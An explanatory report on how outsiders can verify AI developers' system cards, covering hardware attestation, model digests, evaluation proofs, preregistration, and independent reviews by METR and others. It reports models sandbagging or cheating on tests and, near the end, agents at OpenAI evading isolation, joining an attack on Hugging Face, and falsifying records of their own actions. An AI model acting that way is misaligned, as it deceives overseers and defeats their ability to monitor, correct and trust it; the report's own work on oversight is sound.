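Suppose an Apple employee loads a version of the server software that secretly keeps copies of users' requests. Its measurement is not in the log, so iPhones will not use that server. If Apple adds the measurement to the log, iPhones will use the server, but Apple has then committed to publishing the software image, where a researcher might find the copying. Willison (2024), a software developer who reviewed the announcement, considered this the most impressive part of the design.

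The log would be of little use if staff could alter a server after it started. In *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple therefore rules out any special access that would let its engineers bypass the privacy protections, even to fix a serious outage. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* announces tools for outsiders to examine the system, and Apple offers rewards for the flaws they find.

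Apple designed this to protect users' privacy, but an AI developer could adapt it for system cards by having the hardware also measure the weights, system prompt and filters, and printing the same digests in the card. A customer's software could then refuse to send questions to any system whose digests didn't match. The customer would know that the system described in the card was answering, but not whether the card's test scores were right.

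The slowdown from this kind of protection looks manageable. Cai and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B on one graphics chip with and without it. The protected version produced about 3 per cent less text per second when handling 64 requests at once, and about 15 per cent less when handling a single request. They did not test a model large enough to need many chips.

### What attestation asks people to trust

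As Cai and colleagues point out, attestation moves the customer's trust from the service provider to the hardware manufacturer. The manufacturer has to design the chip well and keep its signing keys safe, and the data centre's operator has to keep intruders away from the machines. Researchers have broken hardware protections of this kind. Someone also has to read the published software, because a valid attestation can cover a program with a hidden flaw.

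In its original system, Apple itself designs the server chip, writes the software, runs the data centre and makes the phone that does the checking. Apple has also commissioned an independent audit of its controls over the system that prepares the servers for use. The audit helps, but readers have to trust the auditor as well as Apple.

In June 2026 Apple announced it was extending Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, using Intel processors, NVIDIA graphics chips and a Google security chip. In *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple promises that attestation for the parts that could leak user data will rely on at least two independent vendors, so an attacker would presumably have to defeat both. Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of the Google hardware it uses. According to Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* (2026), Apple would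 phase in the full protections during a summer preview, so early testers lacked some of them.

This is the closest attestation has publicly come to frontier AI. MacRumors' *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* (2026) reports that Apple built its own models with the technology behind Google's Gemini. But no frontier developer seems to have publicly used attestation to show that its chatbot is running the model described in its system card.

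### Llama 4 on a public leaderboard

In April 2025 Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick and advertised its second place on LMArena, a leaderboard where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Meta had entered a different version on the leaderboard, an experimental one tuned for conversation, and had disclosed this in the small print of its announcement. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was a customised model, and changed its rules. It then added the released version, which ranked about 32nd.

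Meta's score and published files were both genuine, but they belonged to different models with nearly the same name. LMArena could have required each entrant to give the digest of its weights and displayed it next to the score. Anyone who downloaded Maverick would then have seen that the digests did not match. Because Meta could have given the wrong digest, LMArena would also have needed to run the public files itself and compare the answers. This would probably have exposed the difference quickly, because the experimental version wrote long, chatty replies full of emojis.

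### Which model ran Deep Think

On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini spends longer on a problem. The dispute over the update was about a closed model, so nobody outside Google could hash the model. Google's safety framework, as Gallagher quotes it, called for new evaluations after "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Google at first answered that Deep Think still ran on Gemini 3 Pro.

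Google's announcement a week later is hard to reconcile with that answer. *Google Unveils Gemini 3.1 Pro, Touting a Leap in ‘Complex Problem-Solving’* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the company described the new model as the upgraded core intelligence behind the previous week's Deep Think update. This supports the Midas Project's suspicion that users had access to the new model before its card came out, but doesn't quite prove it, since "core intelligence" is a marketing phrase and the two products might have used different versions of the weights.

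The test scores don't show which model the record describes either. TechInformed reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1 per cent on the reasoning benchmark, much closer to Deep Think's 84.6 than to Gemini 3 Pro's 31.1. But giving a model more time to think can also raise its score a lot.

If Google did run further safety tests, as it later said, the failure was in disclosure, not testing. Google could have avoided the argument by publishing a separate model card for the Deep Think update, as it had done for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. The Gemini 3.1 Pro card is dated only February 2026, so readers cannot tell from the date whether the card was published before or after the update.

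### A digest in every model's name

One proposal would prevent such confusion by making a digest part of every deployed model's name. Some developers already put dates in the names of fixed versions, such as OpenAI's "gpt-4o-2024-08-06". But a date is only a label, and the developer could change the model without changing it. A digest comes from the files themselves. The developer would first list the parts of the system:

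```
weights          3f9a...
precision        8-bit
system prompt    c21e...
tools            web search 2.1, code runner 1.4
safety filters   88b0...
routing          none
```

The developer would then hash the list and call the model something like "model-4.5-7c91e2", both in the system card and in every reply from the API. A developer that wanted to keep the system prompt secret could use a salted commitment for the system prompt's line in the list.

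Customers of a closed model could not recompute the digest, so they would have to trust the developer to publish the correct one. Publishing it would still make the developer's claim more precise. If Google had published digests of the weights behind Gemini 3 Pro and the new Deep Think, the Midas Project could have compared them in seconds. If the weights differed, Google would have had to publish two different digests or make a false statement that a regulator with access to the files could later expose. The developer could make such an inspection possible by depositing a copy of the system with an outside party, who would release it once it was no longer dangerous.

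The six characters in the example are too few to be secure. They allow about 16.8 million combinations, but a developer that wanted two systems with the same six characters could make trivial changes to each list and expect to find a matching pair after about five thousand tries. The short form is convenient for people, but software should compare all 64 characters.

The name could also change too often to be useful. Many system prompts contain the current date, so the digest would change daily unless the developer left the date blank when hashing the prompt. Companies also test small changes on some of their users, and each change would produce a new digest. It would be better to give the weights and the rest of the system separate digests, so that a customer could tell a new model from a reworded instruction. A service that routes requests among several models should report the digest of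 the one that answered.

Someone with the deposited copy could try to check an old answer by asking the same question again with the same settings. This works only if the software gives exactly the same result each time, which ordinary services do not guarantee. Mei and colleagues made their calculations repeat exactly, but they processed one answer at a time with specially chosen software. A busy service handles many requests together and would probably have to use slower software to do the same. Even an exact match would verify only that one answer. The server would have to attest to the digest in the model's name for a customer to know which model is answering as the reply arrives.

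## Making evaluation results checkable

Once readers know which model a system card describes, they can check its scores by rerunning the tests on that model or by recomputing the scores from the model's original answers. Both methods require much more than the scores themselves, which are often all that developers publish.

### What a checker needs

To rerun a test, a checker needs the exact model version, the test items, the prompts, any tools the model could use, the limit on its time or output, the grading rule and the number of runs. To recompute a score, she needs only the raw outputs, the items and the grading rule.

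The grading rule alone can change a score substantially. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) tested a compressed version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 500 questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The model scored 51.4 per cent overall, but 57.4 per cent when they excluded answers their software could not read. A reader who saw only one of these figures would not know which rule produced it.

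STREAM, a standard for what developers should report about tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, covers most of these details. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts in government, companies, universities and civil society, and published the standard's 28 criteria in *STREAM (ChemBio)*.

| A checker needs | What STREAM asks for |
|---|---|
| Model version | Which versions the developer tested, and whether any was identical to the released one |
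| Test items | Their number and format, and one example |
| Prompts and tools | The methods used to draw out the model's abilities, with example prompts if possible |
| Compute budget | The ceiling on time or output, and the sampling settings |
| Grading rule | The scoring method, the origin of the answer key, and who or what did the grading |
| Number of runs | The number, and a measure of uncertainty |
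| Raw outputs | One example response |

If a detail could help someone build a weapon, the developer can leave it out of the report, show it to an independent body such as a government AI safety institute, and include that body's statement. STREAM covers only the reporting, so a developer could get full marks even if the test itself was bad.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), who all helped write STREAM, applied it to three system cards from 2025 that were written before STREAM existed. They chose the cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro because these were among the most detailed available. Of the 23 criteria they compared, eight were fully met by at least one card and another eight were at best partly met. No card met the remaining seven. For example, none fully described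 how the testers had drawn out the model's abilities, and none stated what specific results would have proved its conclusions wrong. Descriptions of individual tests met fewer criteria than these totals suggest. OpenAI's description of one o3 test met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least partly, while no description of a Gemini test met more than 5 of 19.

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) found much larger gaps when they looked beyond the best cards. Their *Evaluation Cards* database combines about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For ordinary tests, they looked for only two settings, the temperature and the maximum answer length. For tests of agents, which work through a task in many steps, they also looked for the surrounding software, the test plan and the limits on the run. At least one of the details they looked for was missing for 96.5 per cent of the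 combinations of model, benchmark and measure, and none of the agent tests had a recorded plan or limits.

In 180 cases, both the developer and an outsider had reported results for the same model and benchmark. The outsiders supplied 16.6 per cent of the basic settings and the developers supplied none. These figures cover only what reached the database, so a setting that a developer mentioned deep in a PDF may count as missing. On the other hand, the list of settings is short and leaves out the random seed and the hardware, both of which can affect a rerun.

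### From a stated score to a proof

A developer can support a score in six main ways. The table orders them by how hard it would be to fake the score.

| Support | Main cost | What it exposes | What the checker still has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated score | Almost nothing | Nothing | The developer |
| Released transcripts | A safety review before publication | Test items, prompts and any dangerous answers | That the transcripts are genuine and complete |
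| Rerun by outsiders | Running the test again | Test items and methods, at least to the outsiders | That they had the same model |
| Run on hidden items | A third party to write and guard them | The questions, to whoever runs the model | The third party |
| Attested run | Special hardware and careful engineering | Digests of the model, code and items | The hardware maker and the published code |
| Cryptographic proof | Tens of times the computing of the run itself | Nothing about the weights in some systems, a little in others | The proof software and its mathematics |

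The order is only a guide, because an attested run on questions the model saw in training can be worse evidence of the model's ability than an ordinary run on hidden questions.

Transcripts let a checker regrade the answers and find grading mistakes, such as a correct answer that the software rejected for using a different unit. But the developer could edit the transcripts or leave some out. Published questions can also end up in the training data of later models, and answers about weapons may be too dangerous to release. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing one example, redacted if necessary. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4 described a private test of 33 questions on biological weapons but gave no example, so readers could not tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a process.

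Organisations rarely rerun each other's evaluations. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2 per cent of the pairs of models and benchmarks had results from only one party. In 181 cases they could compare the same measure from different organisations, and in 94 of those the scores differed by more than their 5 per cent threshold. Some of these differences will be due to chance. If each organisation's score has a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two honest scores has a standard deviation of 2 × √2, or about 2.8 points, and will exceed 5 points about 8 per cent of the time. Chance alone probably does not explain a rate above 50 per cent, and differences in the unpublished settings may well explain much of it.

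Hidden test items make it less likely that a model learned the answers in training. However, an evaluator who sends the questions through the developer's API gives the developer a chance to save them and train its next model on them. The evaluator could avoid this by running the model on its own computers, but few developers would hand over the weights of a leading closed model.

### Attested audits

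Schnabl and colleagues designed a system for a developer that will not reveal its weights and an auditor that will not reveal its questions. It uses an enclave, a sealed part of a computer that even the machine's operator cannot read, together with the remote attestation that Apple uses in Private Cloud Compute:

1. The enclave starts from published software and creates an encryption key. The hardware signs a statement linking the key to that software.
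2. The developer and the auditor check the statement. The developer then encrypts the model, and the auditor encrypts the questions and the testing code, so that only the enclave can read them.
3. The enclave hashes the model, questions and code, and runs the test in a sandbox, which stops the code from tampering with the digests.
4. The hardware signs a statement containing the digests and the overall score, and the enclave publishes it in a transparency log.
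5. Later, a customer can send a question to an enclave that will run only a model with the audited digest. The reply comes with a signed link to the audit.

The prototype ran on Amazon's enclaves, which could not use graphics chips. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary graphics chip. (Tokens here are the word fragments a model reads and writes, not timestamp tokens.) The price per 100,000 tokens was $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on a similar processor without one, and $0.12 on the graphics chip. The enclave was about 48 times as expensive as the graphics chip. Schnabl and colleagues report 21.7 times, but that matches the ratio for the processor without an enclave. They also had to compress the model to 4 bits per weight because the enclave's memory was limited.

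Newer hardware has removed most of this slowdown. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran models with and without protection on up to eight graphics chips in one machine. With well-configured software, protection slowed the models by about 1 to 3 per cent, even one with 229 billion weights. With standard software, it often slowed them by 30 to 40 per cent. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which may have an interest in the result. They measured only speed, excluding the time needed for attestation, and did not test whether the protection could be broken. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports a clear delay for users on a single older chip, but still describes the method as workable.

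Price is therefore a weaker excuse than it was in 2025. The remaining difficulty is that readers have to trust the hardware maker. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several makers' hardware, so that readers can choose which attestation to believe. This makes a false score harder to pass off, but a flaw in any one of the enclaves could then leak the weights and the questions.

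### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that someone carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the secret inputs. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zk-SNARKs*, a 2024 paper by Tobin South and colleagues, proposed using zk-SNARKs, which are short zero-knowledge proofs that anyone can check without contacting the person who made them. A developer would prove that a model with fixed, hidden weights had achieved a stated score on public questions, and no one would need to trust a chip maker. In 2025, Schnabl and colleagues considered this approach orders of magnitude slower than theirs.

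Proofs have since become much faster. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) describes a system for proving that a given model produced a given reply. In outline, it works like this:

1. The developer publishes a commitment to the weights.
2. Its software runs the model entirely in whole numbers. Ordinary models use decimal fractions, and these can come out slightly differently on different chips.
3. The software commits to the intermediate values and expresses every step of the calculation as an equation between them.
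4. It combines the equations into polynomials and tests them at random points. It derives the points by hashing the commitments, so the developer cannot choose convenient ones.
5. A checker verifies the results without repeating the calculation.

Testing an equation at random points works because two different polynomials of degree *d* can agree at no more than *d* points. Sable picks most of its points from about 2^124 possibilities, so a false equation of degree 3 would have at most a 3 in 2^124 chance of passing one such test.

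On one graphics chip, Sable took 92.5 seconds to prove 4,096 tokens from Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion weights. Solberg puts the cost at 6.4 cents. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that an earlier system, zkLLM, took 388.3 seconds to prove one inference by a model with 7 billion weights. *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a blog post by the company noze, cites a 2025 preprint's figure of 150 seconds per token for a model with 8 billion weights on one processor core, but says the preprint does not describe its experimental setup.

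The largest model with a published proving speed appears to be Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion weights and uses about 16 billion of them for each token. According to Solberg, who has a rival system, Anthropic's FlashProve proves about 111 Maverick tokens a second on one graphics chip when it handles 24 passages of 1,024 tokens together. That is about nine seconds per passage. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) presents a provable version of DeepSeek, whose leading models are larger than Maverick, but the abstract doesn't give that version's size or a proving time.

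| System | Model | Weights | Proving time | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2 7B | 7 billion | 388 seconds for one inference | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 400.7 billion | About 9 seconds for 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | Yes |

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, and each question and its answer total 4,096 tokens. Proving them one at a time with Sable would take about 26 hours on one chip and cost $64. The checker would have to download about 140 gigabytes of proofs and spend more than five hours verifying them on one processor core. She can then grade the answers herself if the questions and answers are public; otherwise, the developer also has to prove the grading.

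Long agent tests are harder to check, because an agent working for hours can use far more than 16,384 tokens, the longest sequence Solberg reports. Sable is also unsuitable for closed models, because each proof reveals a little about the calculation. Solberg estimates that someone could recover the weights after about 20,000 such proofs, the number produced by 20 runs of the 1,000-question test.

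FlashProve hides the weights but proves less about each reply. By default, it checks only whether one token is the most likely continuation of a passage. It can also check every token in a reply against a looser standard, but it does not check random sampling and would accept a reply the developer had cut short.

Both systems also produce proofs about a whole-number copy of the model rather than the version customers normally use. Solberg's copy of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same most likely token as the original at only 86.3 per cent of positions. The effect on test scores can be much smaller. For two newer Qwen models, the copies scored within 1.7 points of the originals on two standard tests. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) treats the use of a copy as a more basic problem than the cost, because the copy is not the model that runs. A developer that publishes such a proof should therefore also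 report how the copy's scores differ from the released model's.

Song proposes checking random samples of the ordinary calculation and allowing for small rounding differences. If a fraction *f* of the work is wrong and the software checks *k* samples, the chance of missing every error is

(1 − *f*)^*k*.

If a tenth of the work is wrong, 50 samples have about a 0.5 per cent chance of missing every error. But Song's default setting tolerates errors in just under half of the work, or just under half of the tokens, which is too lenient for an evaluation. Lowering the limit to a tenth would require about 6.6 times as much computation for proving. The research is also at an early stage, and one of Song's proofs took 450 seconds of graphics-chip time for a model with only 0.6 billion weights.

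### The best of 20 runs

A developer can produce a genuine proof for a lucky run. Suppose a model scores 60 per cent on average, and its score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 2 points. The developer runs the test 20 times and reports only the best result. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 20 will on average be 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so

expected gain = 1.87 × 2 ≈ 3.7 points.

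Readers would see a score of about 63.7 per cent. Picking the best of five runs would add 2.3 points on average, and picking the best of 100 would add 5.

On a test of dangerous abilities, the developer might prefer the lowest score. Suppose its safety framework requires stronger safeguards at 60 per cent, and the model's true average is 62. One run has about a 16 per cent chance of falling below the threshold. The chance that at least one of 20 runs does so is

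1 − 0.84^20 ≈ 97 per cent.

McCaslin and colleagues cite research that found companies had tested several variants of a model to do well on particular benchmarks, and they warn that something similar could happen with safety tests.

Preregistration, which means publishing the plan before the test, makes this much harder. The plan gives the model's digest, the number of runs, the limits, the grading rule, the threshold and the method of combining the scores. The developer can hide the questions and prompts behind salted commitments. It then logs each run when it starts and again when it finishes:

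```
301   plan      20 runs; report the mean; threshold 60
302   run 1     started
303   run 1     finished; score and digest of raw outputs
...
340   run 20    started
341   run 20    finished; score and digest of raw outputs
342   result    mean of all 20 runs
```

If the system card gives only the best score, a reader can find the other 19 in the log and compare the plan with the report, as the COMPare team did with clinical trials. With all 20 scores available, the extra runs make the result more reliable, because their mean has a standard error of 2 ÷ √20, or about 0.45 points.

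The log also shows which runs started but have no result. Suppose 15 of 20 runs finish, with an average of 59. If the other five would have averaged 63, the mean of all 20 would have been 60, the threshold. The developer may have a good explanation, such as a crashed server, but a checker should not accept the 59 without one. If the developer needs to change the plan, it should log the change and the reason before the next run.

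A developer could still run the test 20 times without logging the runs, pick the best set of outputs, log a plan for one run, and submit the chosen outputs as its result. A randomness beacon can prevent this if a value it releases after the plan is published determines the questions or the random seed. Sable supports something similar by having the client supply a value that helps set the seed.

Fresh randomness does not help if the developer uses the private runs to choose a method. It might try 20 prompts, find one that makes the model do badly at chemistry, and register only that one. The registered score would be accurate for that prompt, but readers would never learn about the other 19. A completeness attestation like the one in Reilly's draft should therefore cover private trials as well as registered runs.

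Preregistration seems to be very rare in AI evaluation. *Evaluation Cards* has a field for a link to a preregistered plan, and it was empty for every benchmark in the database.

### What a perfect proof leaves open

If a developer has logged every run and its proof has no flaws, the proof shows that running these weights on these test items with this code produced this score.

Even if a result is proved, the test may be a poor measure of the risk. OpenAI's card for o3 reported a score of 59 per cent on a virology troubleshooting test, the same as its earlier model o1, which suggested that the new model was no more capable. OpenAI had used a version in which each question has one correct answer. The test's designer, SecureBio, later gave both models a harder version, in which they had to pick out every correct answer. According to Reed and colleagues, o3 then scored 44 per cent and o1 scored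 35. SecureBio published its recommended method only after OpenAI's card came out, so OpenAI could not have followed it. But a valid proof of the two equal scores would not have shown readers the improvement.

An evaluation may understate a model's abilities if the testers use a weak prompt. Llama 3.1 8B scored 58.9 per cent on MMLU when Schnabl and colleagues ran it uncompressed on a GPU with no worked examples in the prompt. They cite a score of 66.7 per cent for Llama with five examples, and attribute the difference to prompting. On a test of dangerous abilities, a gap of nearly 8 points could leave a model below a threshold that it would cross if an attacker used the better prompt.

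The model may have seen the test items in training. A proof that it gave certain answers does not show how it learned them, and the companies that Wan and colleagues scored did not adequately explain the overlap between training data and test items. Hidden test items guard against this problem better than any proof, as long as nobody has leaked them or used them before.

Finally, the model may behave differently when nobody is testing it. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so developers could miss dangerous abilities before release. If a model recognises a test and deliberately answers badly, the proof of its low score will still be valid.

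## Finding out whether the contents are true

In two recent disputes, nobody doubted that the documents were genuine, and both sides could read the same rule and test result, but they still disagreed about whether the developer had broken its own safety framework.

### Two disputes over genuine documents

In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI argued that its Preparedness Framework required safeguards against misalignment only for models that could work alone for long periods. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, adds that OpenAI says it has no robust way to measure that ability. On OpenAI's reading, then, the duty depends on an ability that the company cannot yet measure well.

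A digest of the framework would confirm its wording, which both sides already accept. Drafts and emails from when OpenAI wrote the passage would be more useful, because they might show what its staff meant, but outsiders don't have them.

xAI's rule had a number in it. In August 2025 the company published a framework under which it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model under pressure will contradict what it appears to believe. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 per cent. xAI's answer was that it had designed the model for coding, so the limit did not apply. Gallagher replies that the risk of losing control is arguably greater when a model acts as an agent, as coding models often do.

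A timestamped copy of the August framework could show whether xAI had written an exemption for coding models before it released such a model. Gallagher mentions no such exemption. But the copy could not show whether it makes sense to apply the limit to a coding model, or whether 71.9 per cent was an accurate measurement.

xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, for which Gallagher gives an "honesty rate of 49%". Since she describes this as just below the threshold, she presumably means the rate of lying. On a test of 1,000 questions, the standard error of such a score would be

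√(0.49 × 0.51 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 1.6 points,

so the model's true rate could easily be above the limit.

### Evidence the developer does not control

Checking whether a statement is true requires evidence that whoever made the statement could not influence. Some of this evidence comes from other people's records, such as the patches that software maintainers wrote for the bugs in Anthropic's ledger. Suppose a developer states in a timestamped incident report that its agents had access to another company's servers for two hours, but that company's logs show two days of access. The logs reveal the error, and the timestamp stops the developer from claiming that it originally reported two days.

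A developer's records can mislead even if the developer is honest. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three cybersecurity evaluations in which its models had reached the open internet because of a configuration mistake. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports a fourth case, from January, which the company did not discover until August. If Anthropic had signed and timestamped a statement in July that it knew of three cases, the statement would have been authentic and sincere, but readers would still have had the wrong total.

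Rerunning a test can expose a wrong score, within the test's limits. A rerun is more convincing if the developer set the test's questions, settings and threshold in advance, because the developer then can't dismiss a different result by saying it used another method.

Employees may know about tests that were never documented. SB 53 protects some of them from retaliation, mainly those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. An engineer who finds a suppressed result while working on something else may therefore have less protection than she expects.

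Fixed documents help a whistleblower. If she leaks a file and its digest matches an entry in a public log, the developer cannot plausibly call the file a forgery. She may not need to leak anything, because she can point to a sentence in a published system card and tell a regulator which records would contradict it.

A penalty for false statements, such as the one under SB 53, gives a developer a reason to check its claims before publishing them. Anyone enforcing the rule has to prove both what the developer said and what was true at the time. Dated copies of the developer's disclosures prove only what it said.

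They can also make a vague complaint about broken promises specific. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to define AI Safety Level 4 (ASL-4) by the time it reached ASL-3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* compared the old promise with the policy then in force and reported that Anthropic had not publicly defined ASL-4.

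Anthropic called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to an October 2024 revision that changed how the levels worked. After the article came out, it added that the current policy defined the capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete replied that the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests meant to show that a model was approaching the thresholds, and that the current policy did not include these. Obsolete also corrected its article to say that one of Anthropic's marked-up comparisons discussed the change. The old versions helped both sides, and the remaining disagreement was much smaller than the headline suggested.

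### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Most of what the public knows about the accuracy of these documents comes from outside reviewers to whom a developer has given access. According to METR (2025), Anthropic supplied redacted and unredacted drafts of a risk report for a first review in 2025, and METR obtained further evidence in writing and in conversation. *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that METR interviewed an Anthropic employee to verify many of the claims. METR's questions also helped speed up some changes in Anthropic's practices.

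In February 2026 Anthropic gave a small METR team the full text of its report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, meaning actions the model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. The team also saw a draft of an internal review and received answers to more than two dozen questions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) assesses the five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version, which ordinary readers could not have done. Anthropic had labelled four of the passages as intellectual property, but METR found that one of these was commercially sensitive and contained no intellectual property. METR thought that publishing all five would have done Anthropic some harm without telling the public much more about the risk, although Anthropic could have released part of one.

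METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was "very low but not negligible". It was less sure about one of the supporting claims, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be capable of hiding bad goals from Anthropic's tests. METR suspected that the model could often detect when it was being tested. It had also found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated on METR's tasks, compared with five for the previous model, though it had not tested the two in the same way.

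Some of what METR learned did not appear in the public report. Anthropic told METR privately about methodological problems in an experiment that tested whether the model could carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed, and said that the model probably performed worse than Anthropic had reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments.

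METR based its conclusion on publicly observable evidence as well as on its access. In a summary of the review, METR (2026) says it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

### One missing answer out of sixteen

METR's next review produced the clearest example so far of an authentic document with a false sentence in it. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was not close to automating research and development. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 employees on whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months if Anthropic made modest improvements to the tools around it. Anthropic wrote that none of the participants believed the model met this threshold.

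Five of the 16 had first given less reassuring answers, and Anthropic had gone back to them for clarification. Anthropic disclosed in correspondence with METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the published sentence was "not accurate". METR had also relied on the public account until it learned more about the follow-ups, and had written in its March review that all five employees changed their answers.

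The other 15 answers were weaker evidence than they looked. The most reassuring option on the form was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent, so someone who put the chance at 40 per cent would have ticked the same box as someone who put it at 1 per cent. The survey's title and wording also made clear that Anthropic planned to use the answers to rule out a higher risk level.

In a summary of the original review, METR (2026) says if it had relied only on the evidence in the Risk Report, it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low. It agreed because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field of research. METR expected Anthropic to correct the sentence about the survey.

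Anthropic had considerable control over both reviews. A nondisclosure agreement let it remove sensitive information, and METR could tell readers if it did. Anthropic removed nothing from the research review, and METR reworded one minor point in the sabotage review. Anthropic also had a general right to veto publication, which METR wants to eliminate in future reviews. Anthropic never used the veto, but readers can't be sure that a much harsher review would have been published. However, METR was free to say publicly that a review was under way, so people could have noticed if it never came out.

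METR reviewed four developers, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and says in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that it had more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than in earlier work of this kind. According to a METR summary reposted by backlist as *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies let METR test internal models and read the models' reasoning. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company could then approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed.

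### Six days at OpenAI

The review of the Hugging Face break-in started from an incident rather than a report. Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and published their findings on 26 August 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of the investigation in unusual detail.

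They agreed with OpenAI to examine seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. OpenAI chose the period they would examine, 26 June to 13 July. The agreement left out the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation, and earlier episodes in training, where agents had been communicating without permission since May. The three took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, which they estimate was worth about $400,000.

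The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists the access that METR thinks a thorough investigation requires. The three researchers had some of it:

| METR's requirement | What they had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved | One of the two main models, GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the unreleased one behind about 95 per cent of the agents |
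| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps, and 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board |
| Interviews with staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None, because the origin of the behaviour in training was outside the scope |

OpenAI said its own researchers could not use the unreleased model either. The original plan was for two days on site, but OpenAI invited the team back twice and supplied more data when the first batch proved too limited.

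OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published account. The researchers could describe the general terms and tell readers if something important was missing. They report that, apart from the redactions they mention in the text, such as some background on how OpenAI had trained and used the unreleased model, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions. They also changed emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They did not see OpenAI's own report on the incident before it came out, and checking it was not part of their job.

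The main facts come from their own analysis. They found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. (Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) put the number on the message board in the thousands.) To check whether OpenAI had given them most of the relevant transcripts, they tried to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to the agents that wrote them. They concluded that the agents in their data had written well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages.

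The researchers were less certain that the transcripts were accurate. OpenAI attested that it had not redacted them, and the researchers saw no sign that it had. But some agents had learned to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained false entries, all of them small, obvious tests. The researchers looked for subtler falsification and found none, but they could not rule it out.

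This result suggests that logging will not solve the problem. If OpenAI had hashed and timestamped every transcript as soon as it was complete, the digests would have shown that nobody changed the files afterwards. They would not have revealed the false entries, which were already in the files when they were hashed.

The researchers also had far more text than they could read. They gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, and it tended to accept the attacking agents' view of events. They did not catch it lying, but they are not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

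A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, the LessWrong copy of the report, objected to the restrictive terms and to OpenAI taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates air crashes in the United States, and suggested making it compulsory after serious incidents. The objection to the scope is fair, since the public still has no outside assessment of how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. But the three researchers considered the investigation an excellent precedent, and without it outsiders would have had only OpenAI's account of what its agents did.

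### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

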